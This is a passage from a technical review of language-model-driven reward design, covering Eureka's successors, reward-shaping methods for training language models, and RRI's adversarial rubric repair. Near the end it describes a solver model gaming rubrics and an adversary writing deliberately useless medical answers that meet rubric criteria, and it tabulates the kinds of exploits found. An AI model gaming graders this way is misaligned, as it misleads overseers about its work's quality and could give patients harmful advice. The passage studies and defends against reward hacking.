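Eureka needs F before it can search, and F has to measure the right thing. For the humanoid, F was forward progress, and the instruction was to run as fast as possible. Ma and colleagues also trained a humanoid without F. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward program, and a person watched the trained policy and commented in everyday language.

The first policy moved by squatting and jumping forward. When the person asked for running, the next policy alternated its legs but kept its torso low, like a duck. When the person asked for an upright run, the policy hopped on one foot. GPT-4's next program discouraged hopping but dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore the penalty. The fifth program produced a stable, upright run.

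All three faulty gaits move the robot forward, so they all earn credit under F. F could have ranked them by speed, but nothing in it marks a squat jump as the wrong way to run. The person watching the video saw at once that the squat jump was wrong.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students uninvolved in the research two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained on human comments and one of the humanoid trained with the best reward from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained on human comments, although it ran a little slower.

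The study is small, comparing only one pair of policies, and the students only gave a preference. It is still the only place in the paper where the outcome was judged by something other than F, and the students' preference contradicted the ranking by F. A longer search would not have helped, because candidates that scored higher on F would have run faster but not necessarily more steadily. The reward code in the ordinary search worked as intended. The problem was F, which measured speed when people also cared about how the robot ran.

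## Searching reward code with fewer training runs

Searches like Eureka's use nearly all their computation to train policies. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched through 80 rewards for pouring from a kettle. The search took twelve hours on four graphics processors, while the language model's work cost 0.55 yuan in total.

Eureka's greedy selection discards much of the information from those training runs, because only the best program of each round carries over to the next. One of the other fifteen may have combined a good term for gripping the handle with a badly scaled penalty that ruined the result. One unlucky round can also set back the whole search by leaving GPT-4 a weaker program to revise. Later methods try to choose better programs to revise, set the numbers in a program without relying on the language model's guesses, or train each candidate less.

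### A tree of reward programs

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every program in a tree. Each node holds a program, a short statement of the idea behind it, its score on F and a summary of its training. A node's children are revisions of its program.

To decide what to revise next, RF-Agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programs for board games made popular. Starting at the root, it moves to the child with the highest value of

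(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ[√(2 log(N_parent + 1)/N) + v]

and repeats this until it reaches a program that has no revisions yet. Q measures how well a node and its descendants have scored, and the fraction rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. N counts the visits to the node, so the square root favours branches that the search has neglected. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero as the budget runs out.

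Suppose branch A has the highest Q and 12 visits, while branch B has a rescaled Q of 0.75 and only 2 visits. If we ignore v, A scores 1.20 and B scores 1.24 at λ = 0.3, so the search tries B. At λ = 0.1, A scores 1.07 and B scores 0.91, so the search returns to A.

After training policies on the new programs, RF-Agent passes their scores up the tree:

Q ← 0.3 Q + 0.7 × (highest Q among the children)

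If a program has a Q of 0.2 and its best revision reaches 0.8, the program's Q rises to 0.62. The search can therefore keep a weak program that led to a better one, whereas Eureka would have dropped it at once.

On a hard task, all the early programs may score zero, so Q can't be used to choose between them. The search includes v for this reason. To produce v, the language model describes how an expert would carry out the task and rates, from −1 to 1, how well the reward fits that description. The rating needs no training run, but it is only the model's estimate, and it counts for less as λ decreases.

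Each time the search settles on a program, the language model writes eight revisions of it:

- two change the structure, for example by adding or removing a term;
- two change only the numbers;
- two borrow terms from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree;
- one builds on the sequence of revisions that led to this program;
- one has to differ in structure from programs picked at random from the tree.

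Once a program runs, the language model also rewrites its statement of the idea to match the code. Later revisions rely on these statements, and Eureka's examples showed that a model can describe its own reward incorrectly. With GPT-4o-mini, removing both the initial statement and the rewriting lowered the score by 20 per cent for a four-legged simulated robot called Ant and by 35 per cent for a hand turning an object. Using only the revisions that draw on a single program lowered the score by 18 per cent for Ant and 16 per cent for the hand.

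Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and with REvolve, which evolves a population of reward programs. On seven Isaac Gym tasks, each method could try 80 rewards, the same number as in one standard Eureka search. They then trained five policies on each final reward, using new random seeds and the benchmark's default PPO settings. With GPT-4o-mini, the average human-normalised score was 1.70 for RF-Agent, 0.67 for REvolve and 0.63 for Eureka. With GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68, 2.03 and 2.00.

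On ten tasks for two simulated hands, each method tried 512 rewards from GPT-4o-mini, and each final policy trained for 100 million steps. On three of the tasks where human-written rewards worked well, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded their success rate, while Eureka and REvolve reached less than half of it. One search took about 40 hours on four processors.

Because a language model may have memorised rewards for well-known tasks, Gao and colleagues also invented two tasks for the Ant. In one, the Ant had to run to a checkpoint and back. RF-Agent's reward gave a success rate of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for Eureka's and 0.05 for training on success alone. In the other, the Ant had to lie on its back, and the success rates were 0.73 for RF-Agent's reward and 0.64 for Eureka's.

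Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent needs as many training runs as competing methods. It could save runs only by stopping the search once it reaches a good enough score.

### Dividing the search between roles

Chang and colleagues' method, R²E, keeps only the five best programs found so far and gives the language model one of three sets of instructions. As Explorer, the model sees two of the five and must write something different. As Guardian, it sees the best one and makes cautious changes, such as rescaling or smoothing terms. As Evolver, it combines parts of two programs and adds small variations.

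The first round consists of 16 programs written without roles. The Explorer then writes 12 of the 16 programs in the second round, 8 in the third, 4 in the fourth and none in the last. The other two roles share the rest equally. Compared with a fixed, nearly equal split, this schedule raised the Ant's score from 6.58 to 7.26 and the success rate for taking the cap off a pen from 0.73 to 0.90.

On the task of turning an object in one hand, the Explorer's programs scored 4.9 on average, the Evolver's 17.7 and the Guardian's 18.8. Chang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that each role behaves as intended. Timing may explain part of the difference, though, because the Explorer writes most of its programs early, when the five stored programs are still poor.

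R²E was tested on six Isaac Gym tasks and eight two-handed ones. Every method used Qwen3-Max as its language model, with 80 candidates per search and five seeds for the final training. R²E averaged 2.49 on the Isaac Gym tasks, against 2.15 for RF-Agent, 1.85 for REvolve and 1.46 for Eureka. It also had the highest average success rate on all eight two-handed tasks.

Chang and colleagues then varied the budget, which gives more direct evidence on the number of training runs a search needs:

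| Rounds × candidates | Training runs | Ant | Turning an object | Pen cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 0.39 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 0.60 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 0.75 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 0.65 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 0.90 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 24.4 | 0.95 |

Five rounds of 8 programs did better than three rounds of 16 on every task, with fewer runs, so at these budgets revising more often seems better than writing more programs per round. With 80 runs, Eureka scored 6.59 on the Ant and 19.2 on turning an object. With 40 runs, R²E matched the first score and beat the second. Half as many runs may therefore be enough, but the comparison covers only two tasks, and the Ant's score at 40 runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 across seeds.

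### Separating structure from numbers

Eureka improved the human reward for the kettle mainly by changing the weights. A language model can identify that the spout's distance from the bucket matters, but it has little basis for choosing a weight of 30 over a weight of 2. Several methods therefore use an optimiser to set the weights.

R*, by Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), evolves the reward's structure and tunes its parameters separately. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe R*'s evolution step as crossover on syntax trees and its tuning step as tuning from preferences. A syntax tree represents a program as nested expressions, so crossover can move a whole term from one program to another without cutting through a line of code.

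Tuning from preferences starts with pairs of recorded attempts and a judgement of which attempt in each pair is better. An optimiser then adjusts the numbers in the reward code until the better attempt in each pair gets the higher reward. Suppose one attempt keeps the hands close to the handles but never moves the kettle, and scores 10 on the term for hand position. Another scores only 6 on that term, but gets 2 on the term for bringing the spout towards the bucket. With both weights at 1, the totals are 10 and 8, so the worse attempt ranks first. Raising the weight on the spout term above 2 corrects the order. This correction doesn't require training a new policy, but the pair gives no information about behaviour that appears in neither attempt.

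*Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) describes an earlier version of the idea. Its method keeps the structure of the language model's reward code and corrects the parameters when the reward ranks attempts wrongly. For programs that Text2Reward generated zero-shot, with no example in the prompt, correcting the parameters repeatedly during training gave better final performance than leaving them fixed.

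Liu and colleagues' own method, MLREF, makes the individual term the unit of the search. It stores named modules, each a small function with a description of its purpose, and builds a reward as a weighted sum:

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

In each round, the language model proposes three new versions of the store, in which it can add, delete, repair or rewrite modules. MLREF trains one policy on the reward from each version. It rejects versions whose scores fall too far below the best so far and merges the others, keeping the better copy where two modules have the same name. If no version passes, MLREF goes back to the previous store, so a bad round wastes three training runs but doesn't remove any good modules.

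The weights combine the language model's estimate of each module's importance with the correlation, over the course of training, between the module's reward and F, allowing for a delay in F's response. When selecting modules, MLREF also gives a bonus to those that have had little use.

Correlation is a doubtful measure of what a term contributes. A bonus for staying upright may rise throughout training just because the robot is learning to walk for other reasons. Correlation can also understate a term's contribution. In Eureka's example of the hand turning an object, the only reward term stayed almost flat for most of training while the number of successes kept climbing. The correlation over that stretch would be weak, even though the hand had no other reward to learn from.

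On three tasks, removing the store of modules reduced MLREF's performance to 73 per cent of the full version's. Replacing its language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-4o reduced it to 41 per cent, a larger drop than Liu and colleagues found when they removed any part of the search. With GPT-4o, success at removing a bottle cap fell from 0.99 to 0.04.

### Equal budgets and stronger language models

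Liu and colleagues also reran Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks. MLREF, Eureka and RF-Agent all used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and about 80 training runs of 3,000 epochs each, where an epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. MLREF divided its runs among three independent searches and kept the best result. Liu and colleagues then used each final reward to train five policies for 20,000 epochs. On the seven Isaac Gym tasks, the average normalised scores were 3.29 for MLREF, 2.62 for RF-Agent and 2.13 for Eureka.

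One task largely determines these averages. For opening a cabinet, training on F alone gives a success rate of 0.04 and the human reward gives 0.11. The normalised score divides by the difference, 0.07, so a policy that always opens the cabinet scores 13.7, while most other scores lie between 1 and 2. Ma and colleagues had capped each score at 3 to prevent this, but the later comparisons did not. The last two columns below average the published scores for the remaining tasks:

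| Experiment | Language model | Eureka | RF-Agent | Eureka without cabinet | RF-Agent without cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 1.46 | 2.15 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.13 | 2.62 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

With the weakest model, RF-Agent clearly leads with or without the cabinet task. With GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max, most of its lead comes from that task. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Eureka beats RF-Agent once the cabinet task is excluded, and it also beats MLREF, which averages 1.56. R²E still leads both older methods in its own experiment, at 1.36.

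The results on the two-handed tasks were similar. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the average success rates were 0.71 for MLREF, 0.66 for Eureka and 0.65 for RF-Agent. Eureka had the best result on five of the ten tasks and MLREF on only two. MLREF's higher average comes mainly from stacking blocks, lifting a pot and pouring from a kettle, and Eureka's success rate on the last two varied greatly between seeds.

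Chang and Liu disagree on how Eureka compares with RF-Agent, and this deserves some weight because both were promoting other methods and had no reason to favour either of these. A stronger language model may write good programs early, leaving less for a clever search to find. Liu and colleagues' long final training could also have evened out differences between rewards. As in Eureka's own tests, the seeds repeat only the final training, so repeating the whole search might well produce a different ranking.

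### Using uncertainty to choose evaluations

Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to tune numbers when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict the scores of untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The next trial uses a setting whose predicted score is high, or uncertain enough that the actual score could be high. For example, if weights of 1 and 10 have scored 0.2 and 0.6, a trial at 30 is likely to be more informative than one at 9.

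*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (URDP, 2025) alternates between two searches. A language model revises the terms of the reward, using a measure of uncertainty to avoid redundant simulations. Uncertainty-aware Bayesian optimisation then sets the strength of each term.

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, uses much the same division and gives a formula for the uncertainty. The language model writes several versions of each term, and the method compares them both as text and by meaning, using a neural network that turns code into vectors. The uncertainty of a term is

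U = 1 − max(text similarity, similarity of meaning)

If the versions of a speed term have similarities of 0.9 and 0.95, U is 0.05, and the method can accept the term. A smoothness term whose versions reach only 0.3 and 0.4 has a U of 0.6, so the language model writes alternatives before any policy trains on it. This check takes little compute, but it measures only whether the versions agree, so a term with the same mistake in every version gets a U of zero.

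Bayesian optimisation then tunes each term separately, according to how well the robot does on the aspect that term covers. The method recombines the results with new weights. Tuning five terms one at a time is much easier than searching all their settings together, but it assumes that the terms hardly affect each other, when they often do. For example, a robot moves most smoothly when it stands still, so the best settings for smoothness alone may be poor for a robot that has to walk.

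Mo reports that the uncertainty check cut by 20 per cent the training needed to reach a given performance, and that Bayesian optimisation converged 35 per cent faster than tuning by the language model. On nine Isaac Gym tasks, the full method averaged 5.62, against 2.66 for Eureka and 2.78 for Text2Reward. On 20 two-handed tasks, it succeeded 65.6 per cent of the time, against 55.3 per cent for Eureka and 56.9 per cent for Text2Reward. These figures come from five training runs on each final reward.

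Mo doesn't name the language model or state how many candidates each method tried, so we can't tell whether the budgets were equal. The score of 5.62 also can't come from Ma and colleagues' procedure, which caps each task's score at 3. Without a cap, a single task like the cabinet could account for the entire lead over Eureka. The success rates on the two-handed tasks don't have this problem, but they show a smaller gain.

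### Sharing out the training time

A search can also save computation by stopping training on poor rewards early. *ORSO*, by Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), treats the choice among candidate rewards as an online problem. The system repeatedly picks a candidate, trains that candidate's own policy a little further and scores the policy on F. Candidates that do well get more of the training time, while the others get just enough to check whether they should get more. This resembles a multi-armed bandit, except that an arm improves each time the system pulls it.

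If a full training run takes 100 minutes, training 16 policies in full takes 1,600 minutes. Training all 16 for 10 minutes each and then spending another 240 minutes on the most promising few takes only 400. The danger is again short-horizon bias. A reward whose policy scores 0.3 after 10 minutes and 0.4 at the end looks better at first than one whose policy scores 0.05 after 10 minutes and 0.9 at the end. A single early cut could discard the second reward for good. An online method can return to it, but has to keep spending some time on candidates that look bad.

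This way of reducing training can be combined with the others, since a tree search or a store of modules could use it to score candidates. Gao, Chang and Liu did not include ORSO in their comparisons, so nobody has measured how much training it would save them. CARD tests a new reward program on stored trajectories before any policy trains on it.

### Routing traffic between satellites

Nearly all these experiments use the same two sets of robot tasks. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo, 2026) instead applies the idea to a simulated network of 140 satellites in low orbit. Each satellite is a separate learner that decides which neighbour to send a packet to next. The available links keep changing because the satellites move. Here F is the goodput, the amount of data that reaches its destination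 per second.

The LARGE system uses the same language model in three roles. One instance turns the network's measurements into advice, a second (the designer) proposes a reward, and a third (the coder) writes the code. The designer first proposes a reward without a list of the simulator's variables. If the coder cannot obtain or derive a variable the reward needs, it returns the proposal for revision.

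LARGE tries one reward at a time and trains on it for only 0.2 seconds of simulated traffic, which still amounts to about 35,000 training steps. It stops as soon as a reward beats the goodput of the simulator's expert-written reward. With GPT-5.4 and with Claude Opus 4.6, that happened by the third attempt. New learners then trained on the chosen rewards for a full second and routed traffic for 12 seconds without further learning. The table gives averages over ten runs with different seeds:

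| Reward | Goodput (Mbps) | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1,452 ± 132 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 ± 133 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,324 ± 237 | 88.4 |

LARGE had selected both generated rewards for beating the expert's, but neither beat it in the final test. Goodput with the reward from Claude Opus 4.6 was 3 per cent lower than with the expert's, which is well within the variation between runs. With the reward from GPT-5.4 it was 9 per cent lower, although that reward had given the highest goodput at most checkpoints during the one-second training. A rule that stops at the first score above a threshold tends to pick a reward that scored well by chance in its short trial. Short trials also favour rewards from which the agent learns quickly.

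Three short runs were enough to come close to an expert's reward in a field with few published examples to copy. The reward from Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the chosen neighbour against the others available at that moment, whereas the expert's scored each hop on its own. But the stopping rule used the expert reward's goodput as its target, so an engineer without such a reward would need another way to decide when to stop searching.

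## Automatically designed rewards for training language models

Training language models raises the same reward design problem, with the language model as the policy. In the usual formulation, which *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out, the state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. The outcome score is available only when the response is complete. Some algorithms therefore treat the whole response as one action, which makes the task a bandit with very many arms.

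In mathematics and programming, a program called a verifier can supply the score. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this as the standard way to train language models after their initial training on text. The learner is often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

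advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If all responses in the group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight 92 per cent of the time.

Many requests, such as drafting a referral letter, have no verifier. Developers then usually train a preference model on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It gives each response a score r, fitted so that

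probability that response 1 is preferred = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A one-point lead in r corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The language model is trained to maximise r, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In a robot simulator, the outer level could measure whether the drawer was open. For language models, the outer-level score may be another model's rating, and a search that maximises that rating cannot correct the rating model's mistakes.

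### Training the model that writes the rewards

Eureka and its successors never update the language model that writes the rewards, so it learns from earlier trials only through its prompt. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train it as well. Each outer step of their method, DERL, works as follows:

1. The proposer, a small language model with half a billion parameters, writes eight reward formulas.
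2. A separate copy of the inner policy trains on each formula with GRPO.
3. Each copy attempts validation problems held back from its training, and a success check gives its score v.
4. GRPO updates the proposer, using v as the reward for each formula.

With ψ for the proposer's parameters and φ for a formula, the outer gradient is

∇_ψ J = E[v(φ) ∇_ψ log π_ψ(φ)]

This is the ordinary policy gradient, with an entire training run in place of the environment. It needs no derivative of the inner training.

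The formulas combine four predefined terms. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, g₁ records success, while g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the average scores for individual steps in the first, middle and last third of an attempt. One possible formula is g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3. A successful attempt with step scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0 has g₁ = 1, g₂ = 0.5, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 0, so its reward is 1.25.

Cheng and colleagues also ran tests on ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary-school science tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four seeds, for an inner policy with 1.5 billion parameters. RLVMR is an earlier method with a hand-designed reward for individual steps.

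| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new kinds of task | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four terms | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| RLVMR | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one formula | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, a new formula for each stage | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

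A plain average of the terms helped a lot on familiar tasks but hardly at all on new kinds of ALFWorld task. DERL more than doubled the success rate on those new kinds. The jump to 98.2 in ScienceWorld is less impressive because success on new kinds of task there rose by only about one point.

In mathematics, the verifier's reward was harder to improve on. The extra terms there check for a boxed answer, for step markers such as "Step 1", and for the correct answer anywhere in the response. For a model trained on the MATH benchmark, averaging all four terms lowered accuracy from 59.1 to 54.9 per cent, while DERL's formulas raised it by less than two points, to between 60.5 and 60.9 per cent.

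Cheng and colleagues also compared three ways of proposing rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, giving each the same number of trials. The final policy's accuracy was 79.2 per cent with DERL, which trains its proposer, 77.2 with GPT-4o revising the formulas, 76.5 with random search and 75.8 with the verifier's reward alone. During the search, the average accuracy of policies trained on DERL's proposals rose from 75.1 to 78.3 per cent, while the average for GPT-4o's proposals stayed between 76.2 and 77.0. Training the proposer therefore seems to help, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and saw only the previous step's formulas and scores. A current model with the full history might do better.

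When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the term for a boxed answer, the proposer learned to give it a negative coefficient, much as BiPaRS did with harmful advice. But DERL, like BiPaRS, can only use the terms it is given. It also takes a lot of computation. The search for a single ALFWorld formula ran for 16 outer steps, each with eight inner runs of 40 epochs, for a total of 5,120 epochs, compared with 100 for training the final policy. The version with a new formula for each stage needs only about eight full training runs.

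DERL's outer signal is the true objective only as far as the success check can measure it. For example, a correct math answer reached through faulty reasoning still counts as a success.

### Spreading one score over the tokens

When there is no verifier, a designer can still try to get more information out of the preference model. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each token contributed to the score and divide the reward among the tokens accordingly.

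They use two existing attribution methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP masks different combinations of tokens and averages the change in the score when a particular token is restored. In their example, "I like apples" scores 2.1 and the three words contribute 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, which add up to the full score apart from rounding. A softmax then turns the contributions into positive shares that sum to 1. Written out for token t, the new reward is

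r'_t = w₁ E_t r(x, y) + w₂ r_t

Here r(x, y) is the preference model's score for the finished response y to prompt x, and E_t is the token's share. The original reward, r_t, equals r(x, y) at the last token and zero before it. The weights sum to 1. If a three-token response scores 2, the shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and w₁ is 0.8, the tokens' rewards are 0.32, 0.48 and 1.2.

The weights come from a bilevel problem:

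outer level: choose w to maximise the average of r(x, y) on validation prompts

inner level: train the policy with PPO on r', minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model

Bayesian optimisation tries 25 settings of w, with only 80 training samples for each, and a new policy then trains with the best setting. Each trial continues from the best policy so far, so the weights tried later may score higher partly because of progress made in earlier trials.

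The outer signal is a proxy because the same preference model scores responses in both inner training and validation. Koo and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the final policies' responses with the starting model's, which gives the win rates below. HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback are preference datasets, and MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 Turbo also graded.

| Reward | HH-RLHF, preference score | HH-RLHF, win rate (%) | UltraFeedback, win rate (%) | UltraFeedback, MT-Bench |
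|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at the last token | 5.94 | 48.7 | 57.6 | 7.17 |
| SHAP, fixed weights | 5.91 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 7.81 |
| SHAP, tuned weights | 5.99 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 7.37 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 7.61 |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0 | 59.6 | 7.38 |

Combining SHAP and LIME did better than the original reward in every column. Adding a third source, the preference model's internal attention weights, made the results worse, as the last row shows. An ideal search could have avoided this by giving that source a weight of zero, so 25 short trials were evidently too few, as Koo and colleagues acknowledge.

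The first row shows why the choice of outer signal matters. Training on HH-RLHF with the original reward raised the preference score from 5.40 to 5.94, but the trained model won slightly less than half of its comparisons with the model it started from. Koo and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the preference model. However, it won 56 per cent of the comparisons on the questions closest to the training data.

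Koo and colleagues claim that their reward cannot change the optimal policy because it is potential-based. In their proof, the potential is the sum of the contributions of the tokens written so far. Ng and colleagues' theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, but SHAP computes those contributions from the finished response, so the same partial response can have different potentials depending on what the model writes next.

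A simpler argument supports part of the claim. The shares sum to 1 and so do the weights, so the rewards for any response add up to r(x, y), and every policy keeps its original expected return. This would be enough if the learner credited each token with the total. However, PPO credits a token only with the reward that arrives from that point on. That is normally harmless because later actions can't change earlier rewards, but here they can.

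Suppose the model has written token A and must choose between B and C. The response AB scores 1, and SHAP assigns 40% of that score to B. The response AC scores 0.9, and SHAP assigns 90% of that score to C. With all the weight on SHAP, writing B earns 0.4 and writing C earns 0.81, so PPO trains the model to write AC, the worse response.

### A shaping function fitted to preferences

MeRLa, by Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a learned term to the preference model's score for the whole response:

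shaped reward = R_base(x, y) + 0.3 Φ(x, y)

Φ is a small neural network. Its inputs are numerical representations of the prompt and the response, which come from a frozen copy of the starting language model. The outer level adjusts Φ on 64 auxiliary tasks to minimise the sum of three losses:

- a task loss, which is low when the shaped reward ranks the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one;
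- an entropy loss with weight 0.05, which favours spreading out the rewards in a batch;
- a conservation loss with weight 0.1, which penalises departures from a potential-based form.

The preference model and the frozen copy stay fixed throughout. Chu describes an inner loop of reinforcement learning, but the published algorithm trains no policy while it learns Φ. It therefore tests only whether a reward ranks recorded pairs correctly, not whether it produces a good model. In effect, Φ corrects the preference model, and its outer signal is also a proxy. After learning Φ, MeRLa freezes it and trains the policy with GRPO as usual.

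With LLaMA-3-8B as the policy, adding Φ raised average scores over three runs on three benchmarks. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests instruction following, rose from 84.3 to 90.8 per cent. Accuracy rose from 44.5 to 53.4 per cent on MATH and from 74.8 to 81.2 per cent on IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check. The gain on AlpacaEval was smaller with better base rewards, at 4.2 points with a reward for individual reasoning steps and 3.5 with an ensemble of five preference models.

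These figures need some caution. Chu reports a win rate of 61 per cent for LLaMA-3-8B before training, which is implausibly high if the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, as it normally is on AlpacaEval 2.0. The entropy loss is supposed to spread the rewards out, but their standard deviation fell from 0.80 to 0.35. The experiments also lack a baseline that trains the preference model further on the same pairs, so they don't show that a separate shaping function is needed.

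Chu's claim of policy invariance fails for a different reason than Koo and colleagues' claim does. Chu writes Φ(x, y) as a sum of changes in a potential from token to token. When γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, but the potential of the finished response remains, and it depends on which response the policy chooses. Any scoring function can be written this way by setting the potential of each finished response to its score and the potential of each unfinished response to zero. A small conservation loss therefore doesn't show that Φ preserves the ranking of responses.

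Setting the potential of every finished response to zero would fix the proof. But Φ would then add the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, GRPO would subtract that amount with the group mean, and training would go exactly as it does without Φ. If Φ did cause the gains, it did so by changing the relative scores of responses, which the guarantee was supposed to rule out.

### Attacking the rubric before training on it

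For open-ended professional work, developers often score responses with a rubric, a list of things an answer should contain and errors it should avoid. Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points. A judge model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points in the rubric.

A language model can write the rubrics too, but it tends to write criteria that an answer can meet by naming the right topics. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes a system, RRI, that looks for such weaknesses before and during training:

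1. A proposer model writes a medical task, retrieves reference passages and writes a rubric based on them.
2. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. The judge scores both. If the honest answer does not lead by at least 0.20, the model rewrites the task and the rubric.
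4. The system adopts a rewrite only if it reduces the lead of a fresh exploit over the honest answer. After at most two rounds, the task enters the training set even if the adversary still wins.
5. The solver, the model in training, learns from the rubric scores with GRPO. When it games a rubric itself, the system adds criteria to that rubric.
6. At regular intervals, another model reads the graded answers and the confirmed exploits and rewrites the proposer's instructions.

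Only the solver's weights change. The better answer must meet any new positive criterion and the exploit must not, while the reverse holds for a new negative criterion. One answer about stroke prevention in an 82-year-old used the right risk score but gave one point for age instead of two, and recommended a reduced dose without justification. The original rubric missed both errors. After the repair, the average reward for the solver's answers to this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

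Changes to the instructions carry these lessons to later tasks. After seventeen versions, the proposer's list of known exploits ruled out verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses" and required each criterion to be a specific claim that is either true or false. An optimiser rewarded only for making the adversary lose could succeed by writing rubrics that are too easy on honest answers, so the system also penalises versions that raise honest answers' scores too far.

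Dai and colleagues tested the solver on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. The score includes a small adjustment for length. The baseline trains on generated tasks in the same way, but with fixed instructions and no repairs.

| Solver | Judge | Before training | Baseline | RRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | GPT-5.5-Chat | 0.329 | 0.424 | 0.533 |
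| 27 billion parameters | GPT-5.5-Chat | 0.374 | 0.392 | 0.516 |
| 9 billion parameters | the untrained solver | 0.348 | 0.418 | 0.521 |

In the last row, the untrained solver also served as proposer and adversary. RRI's lead over the baseline stayed between 11 and 13 points in all three settings when GPT-5.4, the benchmark's official judge, regraded the same answers. This check is especially useful for the last row, where a much weaker model had judged both the training and the original test.

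Most of the gain came without the adversary. In the first setting, revising the instructions without an adversary raised the score from 0.424 to 0.506, and the adversary added another 2.7 points, which is a small difference between individual training runs. The revisions also drew on a comparison between the generated tasks and the benchmark, including the mix of task types and the share of negative criteria, so part of the gain could come from practising on tasks more like the test.

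That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger solver also improved on tasks outside medicine. On 550 finance and legal tasks from PRBench Hard, its score rose from 0.189 to 0.255, while the baseline gained 1.2 points. On ProfBench, which has only 40 tasks in science and business, RRI gained 8.0 points and the baseline gained 4.7.

RRI's outer signal is a proxy throughout, because models write the rubrics, mark the answers and decide which answer is better. The physicians' rubrics are used only in the final test. The repairs were also far from complete. In the first setting, they reduced the exploit's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer reached the required lead of 0.20 on only 22 per cent of repaired tasks.

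### What the exploits had in common

Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 suspected exploits from training runs aimed at the three benchmarks. In each case, a model compared the solver's answers to a task without seeing the rubric and chose one that had scored at least 0.15 below the top-scoring answer. GPT-5.5 then assigned each pair of answers to a category. The table gives the percentage of cases in each category.

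| Category | HealthBench Professional | PRBench | ProfBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong or unsafe content | 33 | 39 | 22 | 33 |
| Ambiguous wording | 35 | 21 | 21 | 29 |
| No reward failure: the preferred answer was not better | 12 | 24 | 24 | 17 |
| A criterion was wrong, outdated or arbitrary | 9 | 14 | 32 | 14 |
| Reward for citations the judge could not check | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
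| No credit for something the task required | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

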